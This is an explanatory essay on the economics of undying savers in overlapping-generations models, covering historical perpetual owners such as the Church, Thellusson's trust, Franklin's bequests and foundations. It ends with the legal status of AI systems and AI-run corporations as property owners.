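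The mortal savers' discount rate does not appear in this condition. It matters only through r, which depends on how much they save.

At first, the undying saver is too small to affect the interest rate, r. As its share of the capital stock grows, its saving adds enough capital to lower r. The share stops growing when r reaches ρ plus the growth rate. At that rate, the mortal cohorts still hold some retirement savings, and the undying saver owns the rest of the capital.

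The undying saver's patience therefore determines the long-run interest rate, but its share of the capital also depends on how much other people save for old age. Its initial wealth affects only how long the economy takes to reach this long-run state. If there were several undying savers, the most patient would eventually own all the capital that mortals don't hold, as in the Ramsey outcome.

### A worked example

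In the two-period model, people work for 30 years and are retired for 30. Suppose the economy does not grow, the mortal savers have a discount rate of 4%, and the undying saver has a discount rate of 1%. Production is Cobb–Douglas, so owners of capital receive the same fraction of income, α, however much capital there is. Capital wears out completely within 30 years, so each cohort has to replace the whole stock.

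If Y is output over one period, wages are (1 − α)Y, and the young save a fraction s of them, about 0.23 at a 4% discount rate. The owners of capital together receive αY, from which they must replace worn-out capital. An undying saver with logarithmic utility saves a fraction β₀ of everything it receives, where β₀ is the weight it gives to wellbeing 30 years later, about 0.74 at a 1% discount rate.

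In the long run the undying saver's fortune is constant, so each pound of capital must return 1/β₀ pounds. The return on a pound is αY divided by the capital stock, so the capital stock must be αβ₀Y. The cohorts own s(1 − α)Y of it, and therefore

cohorts' share of capital = s(1 − α)/(α × β₀).

The table gives the results for different capital shares. They are calculations from a standard textbook model, not forecasts.

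| Capital share (α) | Interest rate before entry | Cohorts' long-run share of capital | Undying saver's long-run share | Years to grow from a millionth of all capital to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | Never |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 94% | 6% | 4,400 |
| 1/3 | 2.6% | 62% | 38% | 590 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 31% | 69% | 240 |
| 0.7 | 7.7% | 13% | 87% | 140 |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 3% | 97% | 80 |

When the capital share is below about 0.24, retirement saving alone pushes the interest rate under 1% and crowds out the undying saver. A higher capital share helps the undying saver because it leaves the cohorts with lower wages to save from and makes capital profitable enough for a patient owner to hold more of it.

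At a capital share of one third, the undying saver's fortune initially grows at 2.6% − 1% = 1.6% a year and doubles every 44 years. A fortune that starts at a millionth of all capital takes nearly 600 years to reach 1%, and another 230 to reach half of its final share. If all the other savers were also undying, with a discount rate of 4%, the interest rate would start at 4% instead of 2.6%. The patient saver would reach 1% in about 310 years and eventually own everything. Retirement saving therefore both slows the patient saver's growth and limits its final share.

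Economic growth does not change the shares in the table. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the undying saver needs an interest rate two percentage points higher. But the rate before the saver enters is also two points higher, because each cohort's savings have to provide the capital for a larger economy than the one that paid its wages.

Greater patience would not remove the limit either. At a capital share of one third, an undying saver with a discount rate of almost zero would end up with 54% of the capital and spend almost nothing. The saver with a 1% rate owns 38% of the capital but spends about 3% of the economy's output, because most of what its capital earns goes to replacing worn-out capital.

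The mortal workers gain from the undying saver's presence. In the long run, the capital stock is twice as large as it would be without the saver, and wages are 26% higher. Workers can spend 26% more when young but 21% less when old, because their savings earn 1% a year instead of 2.6%. By their own preferences, the two changes together are worth as much as a 13% increase in spending at both ages. The cohorts own more capital than they would without the saver, though their share of the total falls from 100% to 62%.

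### Pasinetti's paradox

In 1962 the economist Luigi Pasinetti reached a closely related result by simply assuming how much each class saves. In Pasinetti's model, capitalists live entirely on profits and save a fixed fraction of them, while workers save a fraction of their wages and of the interest on their savings. As Michl explains in *Pasinetti Paradox*, the long-run interest rate is then

r = growth rate of the economy/fraction of profits that capitalists save.

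This formula doesn't depend on the workers' saving or the technology. It also applies to the undying saver, which earns r on its wealth and spends a fraction ρ of that wealth. The undying saver therefore saves a fraction (r − ρ)/r of its income, and the formula gives r = ρ + the growth rate. With a 1% discount rate and 2% growth, r is 3% and the undying saver saves two thirds of its income.

Workers cannot permanently lower the interest rate by saving more. The rate falls at first, but the lower rate reduces the capitalists' income and therefore their saving. Their share of wealth then falls until the interest rate returns to its original level. In the worked example with a capital share of one third, if the young save 30% of their wages instead of 23%, the undying saver's share of wealth falls from 38% to 19%, while output, wages and the interest rate end up unchanged.

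Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, finds the same displacement in a model that combines workers who live for two periods with capitalists who pass on their wealth. If workers expect a longer retirement and save more for it, they own a larger share of the capital, but the total does not increase. If today's workers pay for a more generous state pension, they save less privately and the capitalists' share rises.

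Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani replied to Pasinetti in 1966 that the formula holds only if workers save little enough relative to capitalists. If workers save more, their wealth grows faster than the capitalists', and the capitalists' share tends towards zero. In the worked example, the undying saver's share tends towards zero if the young save more than 37% of their wages, as they would with a discount rate below about 1.8%.

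Mortals who are slightly less patient than an undying saver can still crowd it out. If the mortals had the same 1% discount rate as the undying saver, they would save 43% of their wages and push the interest rate down to 0.5%. At that rate the undying saver would gradually spend its fortune, but the mortals would still save because they would have no wages in old age.

Economists later argued about whether real economies have one class of owners or two. Stiglitz thinks workers normally save too little to drive out the capitalists.

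### Savers and spenders

The limit on the undying saver depends on other people saving for retirement, and many people save very little. Mankiw (2000), in *The Savers-Spenders Theory of Fiscal Policy*, reports that the poorest 40% of American households by wealth owned 0.2% of household wealth, an average of $900 per household, while the richest 5% owned 60%. Mankiw also cites an estimate by Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers that transfers between generations account for the "vast majority" of American capital formation.

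Mankiw therefore proposed a model with two groups. Savers care about their descendants and plan like people who never die, while spenders consume their entire after-tax wage. Since the spenders own nothing, the long-run result is the Ramsey outcome, the same as in the worked example with the cohorts' saving rate, s, set to zero.

Real populations are somewhere in between. Mankiw and John Campbell estimated in 1989 that about half of income goes to people who spend what they currently earn. If half of wages in the worked example went to such people, the cohorts' savings would be half as large, and the undying saver's share would be 69% instead of 38%.

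Public debt also benefits the savers in Mankiw's model. Suppose the government borrows to give everyone a tax cut and then pays interest on the debt for ever. The spenders consume their tax cut, which leaves less for investment and raises the interest rate. The higher rate leads the savers to save more until the capital stock recovers. If the taxes do not distort anyone's decisions, the debt has no long-run effect on the amount of capital, but everyone pays taxes to cover interest that only the savers receive.

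If the government pays the interest with a proportional income tax, the debt does reduce the capital stock. Mankiw calculates that when taxes are a third of income and debt is a sixth of the capital stock, each extra dollar of debt reduces capital by about $1.13 in the long run.

### Altruistic and less altruistic families

Thibault, in *Existence and specific characters of rentiers*, shows that Mankiw's division between savers and spenders can arise among families who all care about their children, but to different degrees. In the model, everyone lives for two periods and can leave a bequest but not debts. In the long run, only the most altruistic families leave bequests. They determine the interest rate however few they are, and the others save only for their own retirement.

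A line of heirs is then in the same position as the undying saver, provided that every heir is equally altruistic. In Thibault's Cobb–Douglas economy, parents leave bequests only if the weight they give their children's wellbeing exceeds s(1 − α)/α. In the worked example, with a capital share α of one third, this threshold is 0.46. That is equivalent to a discount rate of 2.6% a year, which equals the interest rate before entry.

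The number of altruistic families does not affect the condition, but it does affect the size of each family's bequest. When there are fewer families to hold the same remaining capital, each is richer. Thibault also lets people choose how much to work, and finds that the altruists live on their capital without working if they are a small enough part of the population. Suppose people value leisure as much as their spending in youth and old age combined. With the other values from the worked example, Thibault's formula implies that the altruists stop working if they make up less than about 2.2% of the population.

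Heirs who live off their capital are not necessarily the most patient ones. Parents who gave their children's wellbeing as much weight as their own would pass on the whole inheritance and all of its return, so they would have to work like everyone else.

In these models a family's type is fixed. Stiglitz also considers families who all have the same saving habits but leave bequests only once their wealth passes a certain level. Lucky investments then move some families into the bequest-leaving class, and bad luck moves others out. An undying saver in such an economy would share the remaining capital with a changing set of rich families.

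### Many paths and efficient ones

The worked example has only one possible path because logarithmic savers save the same fraction of their wages whatever interest rate they expect. In *Determinacy of equilibrium in stationary economies with both finite and infinite lived consumers* (1988), Muller and Woodford studied a much more general economy that has both undying consumers and overlapping generations, along with production and assets such as land that never wear out. They found that many paths can lead to the same steady state, and that everyone correctly foresees future prices on each of them.

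Stiglitz explains how this can happen in the economy of workers and capitalists. If workers expect a high interest rate, they may decide they need to save little, and the resulting shortage of capital keeps the rate high. If they expect a low rate, they may save a lot, and the plentiful capital keeps the rate low. So the undying saver's discount rate can determine the long-run interest rate without determining the path to it.

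Undying consumers can also prevent the inefficiency found in some overlapping-generations economies, where everyone could consume more if the economy held less capital. *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (2025) lists Muller and Woodford among the economists who used this approach. The inefficiency occurs only when the interest rate is below the economy's growth rate. At such a rate, a permanent claim to a fixed share of a growing economy's income would have an infinite present value, so an undying household holding one could afford to buy everything.

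This argument applies only to households with a lasting income. In *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Economics*, Muller and Woodford's undying consumers have one because they receive the same endowment in every period. An undying saver with a fortune but no other income does not provide that protection. In the worked example, if the capital share is under 19%, the interest rate is below the growth rate and the undying saver's share of wealth shrinks.

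### How long capital lasts

The result is very sensitive to the assumption that capital wears out completely in 30 years. Mattauch, Klenert and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming wealth inequality by capital taxes that finance public investment*, derive a formula that allows for other rates of wear. Without taxes, it is

cohorts' share of capital = s × (1 − α)/α × (interest over 30 years + fraction of capital that wears out in 30 years).

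At 1% a year, interest over 30 years comes to about 0.35. If all the capital wears out over that time, the bracket is 1.35 and the formula is unchanged. If none does, the bracket is 0.35, and the undying saver ends up with 84% of the capital instead of 38%, assuming a capital share of one third. The saver ends up with 63% if capital wears out at 2% a year, and 47% at 5%.

Durable capital has this effect because a patient owner is willing to hold a lot of it at a low interest rate, while the cohorts can save only a fraction of their wages. If capital never wore out, the stock would be worth about 29 years of national income, compared with 7 years in the original example. Modigliani considered 5 years realistic for the United States, so 84% is an extreme case.

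When capital lasts, growth affects the shares because a growing economy needs more capital than current owners can pass on. If capital never wears out and the economy grows by 2% a year, the undying saver's share is 63% instead of 84%. Stiglitz likewise finds that life-cycle savers own more of the capital in faster-growing economies.

Land never wears out, and its price rises as the interest rate falls. Suppose 5% of income in the original example goes to landowners, and labour and capital divide the rest in the same proportions as before. At an interest rate of 1%, the land is worth about four years of national income. The undying saver then owns 61% of all land and capital.

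### If firms cannot easily replace workers

So far the capital share has stayed constant, but in reality it may change as the undying saver accumulates capital. How it changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. An elasticity of 1, as in Cobb–Douglas production, keeps the share constant. If the elasticity is lower, capital's share of income falls as capital becomes more abundant, and workers have more income to save from.

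Suppose the capital share of income is one third before the undying saver enters. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, the share falls to 26% as capital accumulates, and the undying saver ends up with 13% of the capital. If the elasticity is 1.5, the share rises to 42% and the undying saver ends up with 57% of the capital.

Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Mattauch and colleagues cite a review in which 26 of 31 studies found a value below 1, but also work by Thomas Piketty and others who argue that it must be above 1. New technology could also change the capital share. *Piketty meets Pasinetti* considers the effect of machines that replace workers.

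### Taxes on capital

In the long run, an undying saver passes on a capital tax in full. The saver keeps its wealth constant only if the after-tax interest rate equals its discount rate, so the pre-tax rate has to rise. That rate rises because the saver holds less capital, which also reduces wages.

In the worked example with a capital share of one third, a 50% tax on interest reduces the undying saver's share of the capital from 38% to 21% and lowers wages by 11%, if the government spends the revenue in ways that do not affect private saving. A tax above about 70% leaves the undying saver with no capital.

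Stiglitz argues that a tax on all income from capital would reduce the workers' share of wealth even if they received the revenue, but this does not hold in the worked example. If the young receive the revenue from the 50% tax, their savings fall slightly but total capital falls by much more, so the undying saver's share drops to 13%.

Mankiw concludes that even spenders who own no capital would be best off in the long run with no tax on capital, because the tax lowers wages. They would still be tempted to seize the capital and consume more for a few years. Mattauch and colleagues point out that later work has shown the case for a zero tax to be less general than it first appeared.

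They also show that the result changes if the government invests the revenue in education or infrastructure. In their model, calibrated to rich countries, if the elasticity of substitution is above 0.82, raising the capital tax steadily increases the workers' share of wealth until the dynastic savers disappear. Below that value, very high taxes reduce the workers' share, but moderate ones can still make workers better off, because there was too little public investment to begin with.

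### Centuries of secure ownership

The calculations also assume that nobody ever takes the undying saver's property. Over six centuries, even a small yearly risk of this matters. If the saver has a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything, and treats such a loss as the end of its plans, it discounts the future by an extra 0.5% a year, just as a mortal saver without annuities does for the risk of death. At a capital share of one third, growing from a millionth of all capital to 1% then takes about 870 years, and the chance of keeping the fortune that long is 1.3%. If the yearly risk is above 1.6%, the saver's share does not grow even if the loss never happens.

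A saver that starts with 1% of all capital needs much less luck. If its property is secure, it reaches half of its final share in about 230 years. With the 0.5% yearly risk of losing the fortune, its final share would be 27%, and reaching half of that would take about 310 years. It would have roughly a one in five chance of keeping the fortune that long.

The saver also takes the interest rate as given throughout. This is reasonable for someone who owns a millionth of the capital but not for someone who owns a third, since such an owner might save less to keep returns high.

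## Legal owners that do not die: churches, trusts, foundations and companies

Churches, trusts, foundations and companies can own property for centuries because the law does not give them a lifespan. Like a saver who never dies, they can in theory keep increasing their share of wealth if they earn enough and spend little, but none has come to own most of a large country's wealth.

Lawmakers are part of the reason. A law can make an undying owner spend its wealth, as ageing would; end its ownership, as death would; or make it share its wealth with newcomers, as the arrival of new generations would.

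### The medieval Church

In medieval England, landholders owed payments to their lord, and ultimately to the king, when land passed to an heir. Bishoprics and abbeys never died, so these payments never fell due on their land. The king could also seize a landholder's estate for treason, which an abbey could not commit. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand".

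The payments on inheritance reduced a family's fortune at every death, as an estate tax does now. Land given to the Church was permanently free of them. Because people kept giving the Church land and it seldom sold any, its holdings could grow even if it saved nothing. By the Domesday survey of 1086, bishops and abbeys held roughly a quarter of English land by value.

The Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned further transfers of land to religious bodies. The statute *Quia Emptores* (1290) repeated the ban and protected lords' income by requiring anyone who bought land to take over the seller's obligations to the lord. Kings sold exemptions from the ban, and the Church bought them and went on acquiring land.

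The mortmain laws only restricted the Church's acquisition of new land. The Church kept the land it already had and could spend or save the income as it liked, so the laws did not replace the limits that ageing, death and the arrival of new generations place on the wealth of patient savers. Henry VIII later dissolved the monasteries, between 1536 and 1540. The Crown took their land and sold much of it to private buyers.

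The Church is weak evidence of how much wealth a patient owner could accumulate, because it spent most of its income on clergy, buildings, worship and the poor. If an owner spends all its income, its wealth grows only through gifts, however long the owner lasts.

### A merchant's plan to reinvest everything

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker who died in 1797, wanted his fortune to grow untouched for two generations. He had made part of the fortune by lending to Caribbean planters and supplying goods to slave traders. According to Seymour and Haggerty's *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (2010), he left £23,000 to each of his three sons and £12,000 to each daughter who made a suitable marriage.

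Trustees were to reinvest the income from the rest until all nine male descendants alive at his death had died. The whole fund would then go to his eldest male descendant. The family's lawyer called this "posthumous avarice", but the courts upheld the will, and the House of Lords confirmed the decision in 1805.

Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, reports a well-known estimate that the fund would grow from £600,000 to between £19 million and £38.4 million. When the trust ended in 1856, it held less than £1 million, so it had grown by an average of less than 0.9% a year. At 5% a year, £600,000 would have become almost £11 million.

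Some of the trustees' sales were disastrous. Seymour and Haggerty describe three:

- Thellusson's business premises, valued at £10,000, sold for £3,000 in 1808.
- His country house, valued at £25,000, sold for £15,800 in 1811, partly because nobody could find the title deeds. A firm of solicitors had them all along.
- A Grenada sugar plantation worked by enslaved people, on which borrowers owed £83,286, sold for £3,000 in 1820, because the trustees could not prove good title to the land.

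These losses come to less than £100,000, so they explain only a small part of the gap. Sitkoff blames the trust's fees, the cost of court supervision, and rules that encouraged trustees to hold too many bonds and mortgages. But cautious investment can't be the whole explanation, because even a 3% return, fully reinvested, would have produced £3.4 million. Most of the income must have gone on costs and losses, or never been received.

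Parliament passed the Accumulations Act 1800 before it could see how the fund performed. The Act limited how long anyone could require trustees to reinvest income. The main choices were the lifetime of the person who set up the trust, the 21 years after their death, or the childhood of a beneficiary. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will. After the permitted period, trustees had to pay out the income. The Act was therefore only a partial substitute for ageing, because it ended a trust's saving, as retirement ends a worker's, but never made the trust spend its capital.

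Several American states copied the Act, and a Pennsylvania judge feared that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". England abolished the restriction for most new trusts in 2009 and now lets them last 125 years.

A trust that reinvests all its returns can increase its share of wealth without outperforming other investors, because other owners spend part of their returns. If everyone earns 4% and the economy grows by 2% a year, the trust's share doubles every 35 years. Sitkoff overlooks this spending when he considers the old fears misplaced on the grounds that a trust could gain a disproportionate share only if its investments outperformed all others. The arithmetic behind the public alarm over Thellusson's plan was sound, although the plan failed because the trustees didn't come close to earning an ordinary return after costs.

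### Franklin's 200-year bequests

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, made a longer plan with much less money. According to *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon 1993), Franklin took the idea from a French mathematician's parody of American optimism, in which a character leaves a small sum to collect interest for 500 years. Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for the cities to lend at 5% interest to young married tradesmen. After a century, each city would spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years.

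The table converts Franklin's forecasts at the original exchange rate of $4.44 to the pound. The results for Boston's second century come from the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), and those for Philadelphia's from DeLeon. The first-century results come from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*

| | Planned for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
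|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £1,000 ($4,444) | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After the first century | £131,000 ($582,000) | $391,000 | $172,350 (in 1907) |
| After the second century | £4,061,000 ($18 million) | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

Franklin based his figures on every pound earning 5% every year, with no bad debts, costs or idle money. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, found that the managers in both cities failed to keep the money lent out. The borrowers Franklin had in mind were also disappearing along with the apprenticeship system. Boston made its last loan to a tradesman in about 1886 and invested most of the money elsewhere. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years.

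Philadelphia's shortfall had already arisen by 1907. After a payment of $133,076 to a science museum, the fund held about $39,000 that year, an eighth of what the plan implied for that date. It also finished with an eighth of the planned sum, so from then on it grew at about the 5% Franklin had assumed. Boston's fund did better at first, reaching two thirds of the planned amount after a century, but it finished with a quarter.

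Massachusetts's highest court twice protected the Boston fund. In 1958, the legislature tried to end the trust early and give the money to a technical school that the first distribution had paid for. The court refused to allow this in 1960, because Franklin had also meant to benefit the city and the state in 1991. In 1978, it blocked a plan to promise the money to Boston University. The trust ended on schedule on 30 June 1991.

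Even complete success would not have made the funds important owners. The planned total was about $36 million, a negligible part of American wealth in 1991. Left to grow at 5% for the full 200 years, £1,000 would have become £17 million, but spending most of the money halfway through reduced this to £4 million. The American population also grew by about 2.1% a year between the censuses of 1790 and 1990, so a fund had to grow that fast after inflation just to keep its real value per inhabitant constant.

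### Family trusts that can last for ever

Charitable trusts such as Franklin's may last indefinitely, but until recently most private ones could not. Under the rule against perpetuities, which English courts developed from 1682 onwards, ownership of the trust's property must become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. If that person was a newborn who lived to 90, the limit is 111 years. When the period ends, the beneficiaries can close the trust and take the property, even if the founder wanted it to continue.

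The rule takes the place of death by ending the founder's plan. But the property then goes to the beneficiaries, who are usually the founder's descendants, so the family can keep its fortune if they are patient too.

By 2005, twenty American states had abolished the rule for trusts or extended the period so far that it hardly mattered, in some cases to 1,000 years. More than half the states have now done so. Sitkoff traces the change to a federal tax reform of 1986, which let people put a limited sum into a trust that would owe no further estate or gift tax for as long as it lasted. The limit for transfers at death was $1.5 million in 2005 and is $15 million in 2026. States competed for the business by letting trusts last longer, and local bankers and trust lawyers lobbied for the change.

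Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved into the states without the rule by 2003, a tenth of the trust assets that institutions reported. Some of that money may be in ordinary trusts. Only states that did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts gained assets, which suggests that founders expected trustees to reinvest some of the income.

A 40% tax every 30 years reduces a family's fortune by as much as losing 1.7% of it each year. A trust that avoids the tax could keep its share of wealth with a return 1.7 percentage points lower than a family that pays it would need.

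Other costs offset part of this advantage. Trusts pay fees, and most pay income tax at higher rates than individuals on whatever they retain. Founders also usually let trustees decide how much to reinvest, so beneficiaries can press for more money and ask a court to review a refusal. Sitkoff thinks these payments and taxes make it hard for a trust even to keep up with inflation. A perpetual trust of this kind avoids the tax at each death, but impatient beneficiaries in each new generation can still press trustees to pay out the fortune.

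The law could still shorten some of these trusts. In 1999, Maine's highest court struck down a clause that required trustees to reinvest a quarter of a trust's income for as long as the trust lasted. The property subject to the clause went to the founder's heirs. Delaware, Illinois and South Dakota have removed that risk by changing their laws on reinvestment. Perpetual trusts could also be challenged under state constitutions. Nine of these constitutions ban "perpetuities", including those of five states whose ordinary laws purport to allow perpetual trusts (The Faculty Lounge, *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, 2014).

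None of these laws gives each new cohort part of an old fortune. One American tried to do this through his will. He told trustees to reinvest the proceeds of some property for 346 years, then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American aged 18 or over. In 2004 a Texas court held that the plan was not charitable and broke the rule against perpetuities.

### Foundations and university endowments

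American private foundations may last forever, but tax law generally requires them to pay out about 5% of the value of their investments each year. A foundation that follows the rule therefore spends like a logarithmic saver with a discount rate of at least 5%. Even if its trustees care as much about people in 2200 as about people today, its wealth will shrink relative to that of an immortal saver with a 4% discount rate who earns the same return.

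A foundation that earns 5% a year after inflation and costs, and pays out 5%, keeps its real value constant. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the foundation's share of wealth halves every 35 years. It would need to earn 7% to keep its share.

A payout rule makes a foundation spend from its wealth, much as retirement makes a person do, but the effect is weaker. A foundation that pays out 5% of its assets each year never runs out, however poor its returns, because the payout shrinks along with the fund. If it earns 3% a year after inflation, it still has about half its real value after 35 years and about a quarter after 70.

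University endowments are exempt from the 5% rule, so universities can choose a lower rate. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that American university endowments that started larger earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty's explanation is that large funds can hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments.

Small differences in return matter a lot when the owner never dies. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and two universities each spend 4.5% of their endowment a year. If one earns 6% after inflation, its share of wealth falls by 0.5% a year. If the other earns 8%, its share rises by 1.5% a year and doubles about every 46 years. This advantage doesn't come from patience, since both universities spend at the same rate.

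An endowment's growth is weak evidence of patience or good investment unless one subtracts donations. A university, like the medieval Church, can grow richer while spending most of its investment income if new donors keep giving.

### How long companies last

Legal owners with no fixed lifespan do not necessarily last long. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database, which could be long after its founding, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

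After a company's first few years on the stock market, its chance of death was roughly the same at every age. Newly listed companies died somewhat less often, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors. Listed companies therefore come much closer than people do to the constant death rate of the perpetual-youth model.

The companies' half-life, the time in which half of a cohort disappears, was about ten years, with estimates of 7.0, 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years depending on the method. The lowest estimate is biased because it leaves out every company that survived to the end of the data. The highest corresponds to a death rate of 5.8% a year and an expected remaining life of 17 years.

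British data show a similar pattern. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate darwinism* describes a study of 1,513 companies, of which 19 lasted from 1948 to 2018. For most of that period, about half of the companies survived any given ten years. A constant half-life of ten years would leave 12 survivors after 70 years, so a constant death rate slightly understates the number of very old companies. Daepp and colleagues also found signs of this. At their death rate, practically no company would last two centuries, but some in Japan and Europe have. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company, reputedly lasted from 578 until 2006.

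These death rates greatly exaggerate how quickly the wealth inside companies disappears. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, and shareholders of a company that is bought receive money or new shares. Only 8% of the deaths were bankruptcies or liquidations. At a death rate of 5.8% a year, about 0.5% of companies would go bankrupt or be liquidated each year, and 63% would avoid both for a century. But another 43% of deaths are classed as "unlisted" or "other", which could include many failures. If all of them were failures, the total failure rate would be 3% a year, and only 5% of companies would survive a century without failing.

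Companies also differ from the undying saver because their profits belong to shareholders. A company can reinvest everything for a hundred years, but its shareholders can sell their shares and spend the proceeds at any time. If those shareholders are people, their wealth is still subject to ageing, death and inheritance, even if the company lasts forever. An owner that wanted its wealth to last would spread it over many companies, so that no single failure could wipe it out.

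### Why no undying owner has taken over

Small yearly losses are enough to stop an owner that never dies from accumulating a large share of wealth. The table assumes that the owner earns 5% a year after inflation and the economy grows by 2%. Each of the first four rows adds a new cost to those above it.

| What the owner does with its return | Growth of its share of wealth, % a year | Share after 200 years, relative to the start |
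|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | +3 | 400 times |
| Spends 1% of its wealth a year | +2 | 55 times |
| Also pays 1% in fees | +1 | 7 times |
| Also pays 1% in taxes | 0 | No change |
| Pays out 5% under the foundation rule, with no fees or taxes | −2 | One fiftieth |

A small owner also needs a long time to become dominant. One that began with a millionth of all wealth and reinvested everything would have only 0.04% of it after two centuries. Thellusson's trust lasted less than sixty years, and Franklin's funds began with a total of £2,000, so even with perfect management neither could have shown whether a patient owner eventually dominates an economy.

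Spending is probably the most general explanation. People usually create lasting institutions for purposes that use up the income, such as running a church, supporting a family or educating students. Private trusts that exist only to reinvest are rare, partly because lawmakers have restricted them. Institutions also depend on a succession of managers, much as a lineage depends on its heirs. Franklin's instructions stayed the same for 200 years, but later managers were less interested in lending to tradesmen. An institution that can legally exist for ever may therefore not keep the same discount rate.

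Poor returns and fees explain what happened to Thellusson's fortune better than confiscation or spending does. His case is weaker evidence about future fortunes, because anyone can now buy a low-fee fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. Trustees in 1800 had nothing comparable, and American trust law discouraged trustees from holding many shares until late in the twentieth century.

Confiscation ended the largest case, the English monasteries. Assuming a constant yearly risk may understate this danger, because governments have more to gain from seizing a large fortune than a small one. Listed companies that were larger when first listed tended to survive longer, but size offers little protection against royal confiscation of land.

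Lawmakers have also acted before an owner became large. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act because it expected Thellusson's fund to become large, five years before the House of Lords confirmed that the will was valid. But such restraints can be temporary. The American states that abolished the rule against perpetuities did so mainly to attract trust business, and each had a reason to follow the others because founders could easily move their money to a state with better terms.

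## AI systems and long-lived people as owners

An AI system does not retire, has no fixed lifespan and can run as several copies at once. If AI systems owned property, most of the limits that human lives place on patient savers would not apply to them. AI systems cannot currently own property. Pearson explains in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026) that the law does not let AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, hold assets.

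### What the law allows

To own property, an entity needs legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and bear duties. People and companies both have it, so both can own buildings and sign contracts. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or make related rules.

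Four of those states have passed such laws. Idaho's dates from 2022, North Dakota's from 2023 and Utah's from 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed the fourth. Ohio is considering a bill that would deny AI systems the rights of a property owner (*Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws*, 2026). None of these measures has an expiry date, but the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

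The bans stop an AI system from owning a fortune in its own name, but they still allow a company or a trust to own one and leave an AI system to manage it.

In May 2026 the government of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would run and which could hold assets without any human shareholders. According to BusinessDay, the bill would recognise the corporation, not the AI system running it, as a legal person. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

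The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would leave no human clearly accountable for a company's decisions. Milei replied that regulators would find a defined legal entity easier to deal with than software operating out of sight. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that a Senate committee took the bill up again on 11 August. By 20 August, the bill was still in committee and the government had decided to require a responsible person or legal entity. El Día (2026), in *Reformar las reformas*, interprets this requirement as ruling out a company with no human involvement.

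That amendment would do little to limit accumulation. A company's profits normally belong to shareholders, who grow old and spend them, but a company without shareholders could reinvest all its profits indefinitely, even if a human were liable for its debts.

### What counts as one owner

If the law let AI systems own property, it would have to define where one owner ends and the next begins. Pearson describes an agent as a short program that repeatedly calls a language model. One program can call several models, and one model can serve thousands of programs, each with its own instructions and memory. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain likes to ask whether we are dealing with "an" AI or "some" AI.

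In *How to Count AIs*, which Pearson summarises, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib avoid the question by first creating a legal unit, which they call an Algorithmic Corporation, or A-Corp. An authority issues a signed digital certificate containing a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key can act for the corporation. However many programs share the key, the A-Corp continues to exist and can own property, which a court can take away.

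The proposal assumes that each A-Corp has a human owner on record, so it does not cover an agent that nobody is responsible for. It also does not solve what Pearson calls the incidence problem, which is that a fine paid by the A-Corp may not affect the model, code and memory that together produced the decision.

An A-Corp could keep its key and its fortune for a century while its operators replaced the model behind the key every year. It would then resemble a trust with many successive trustees, and it would keep the same discount rate, and so the same patience, only as long as each new model shared that rate.

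An AI agent might also accumulate wealth without legally owning it, by holding cryptocurrency or paying a person to open an account. Pearson thinks this wealth would be only partly usable, because the agent could not enforce a contract or safely buy property, and would still have to buy computing power and energy from people who mostly deal in ordinary money.

For now, the relevant undying saver is a company, trust or person that uses AI. Even this arrangement could remove some of the obstacles that held back older institutions. If an AI manager cut yearly costs from 1% of the owner's wealth to almost nothing, the owner's share of all wealth after two centuries would be about seven times what it would otherwise have been.

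### Earning power that fades without retirement

People save for retirement because they outlive their ability to earn. An AI system doesn't tire, but its earnings can still fall as newer systems do the same work better or more cheaply.

Suppose an AI system could keep whatever it earned after paying its running costs, and that these earnings fell by 30% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, all its future earnings would be worth 2.9 times the first year's, compared with 20 times if they never fell. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1%, the system would spend 1% of its total wealth in the first year, which is 3% of that year's earnings, and save the other 97%. Its total wealth would then grow at 4% a year, the same rate as for any other saver who never dies and has the same discount rate.

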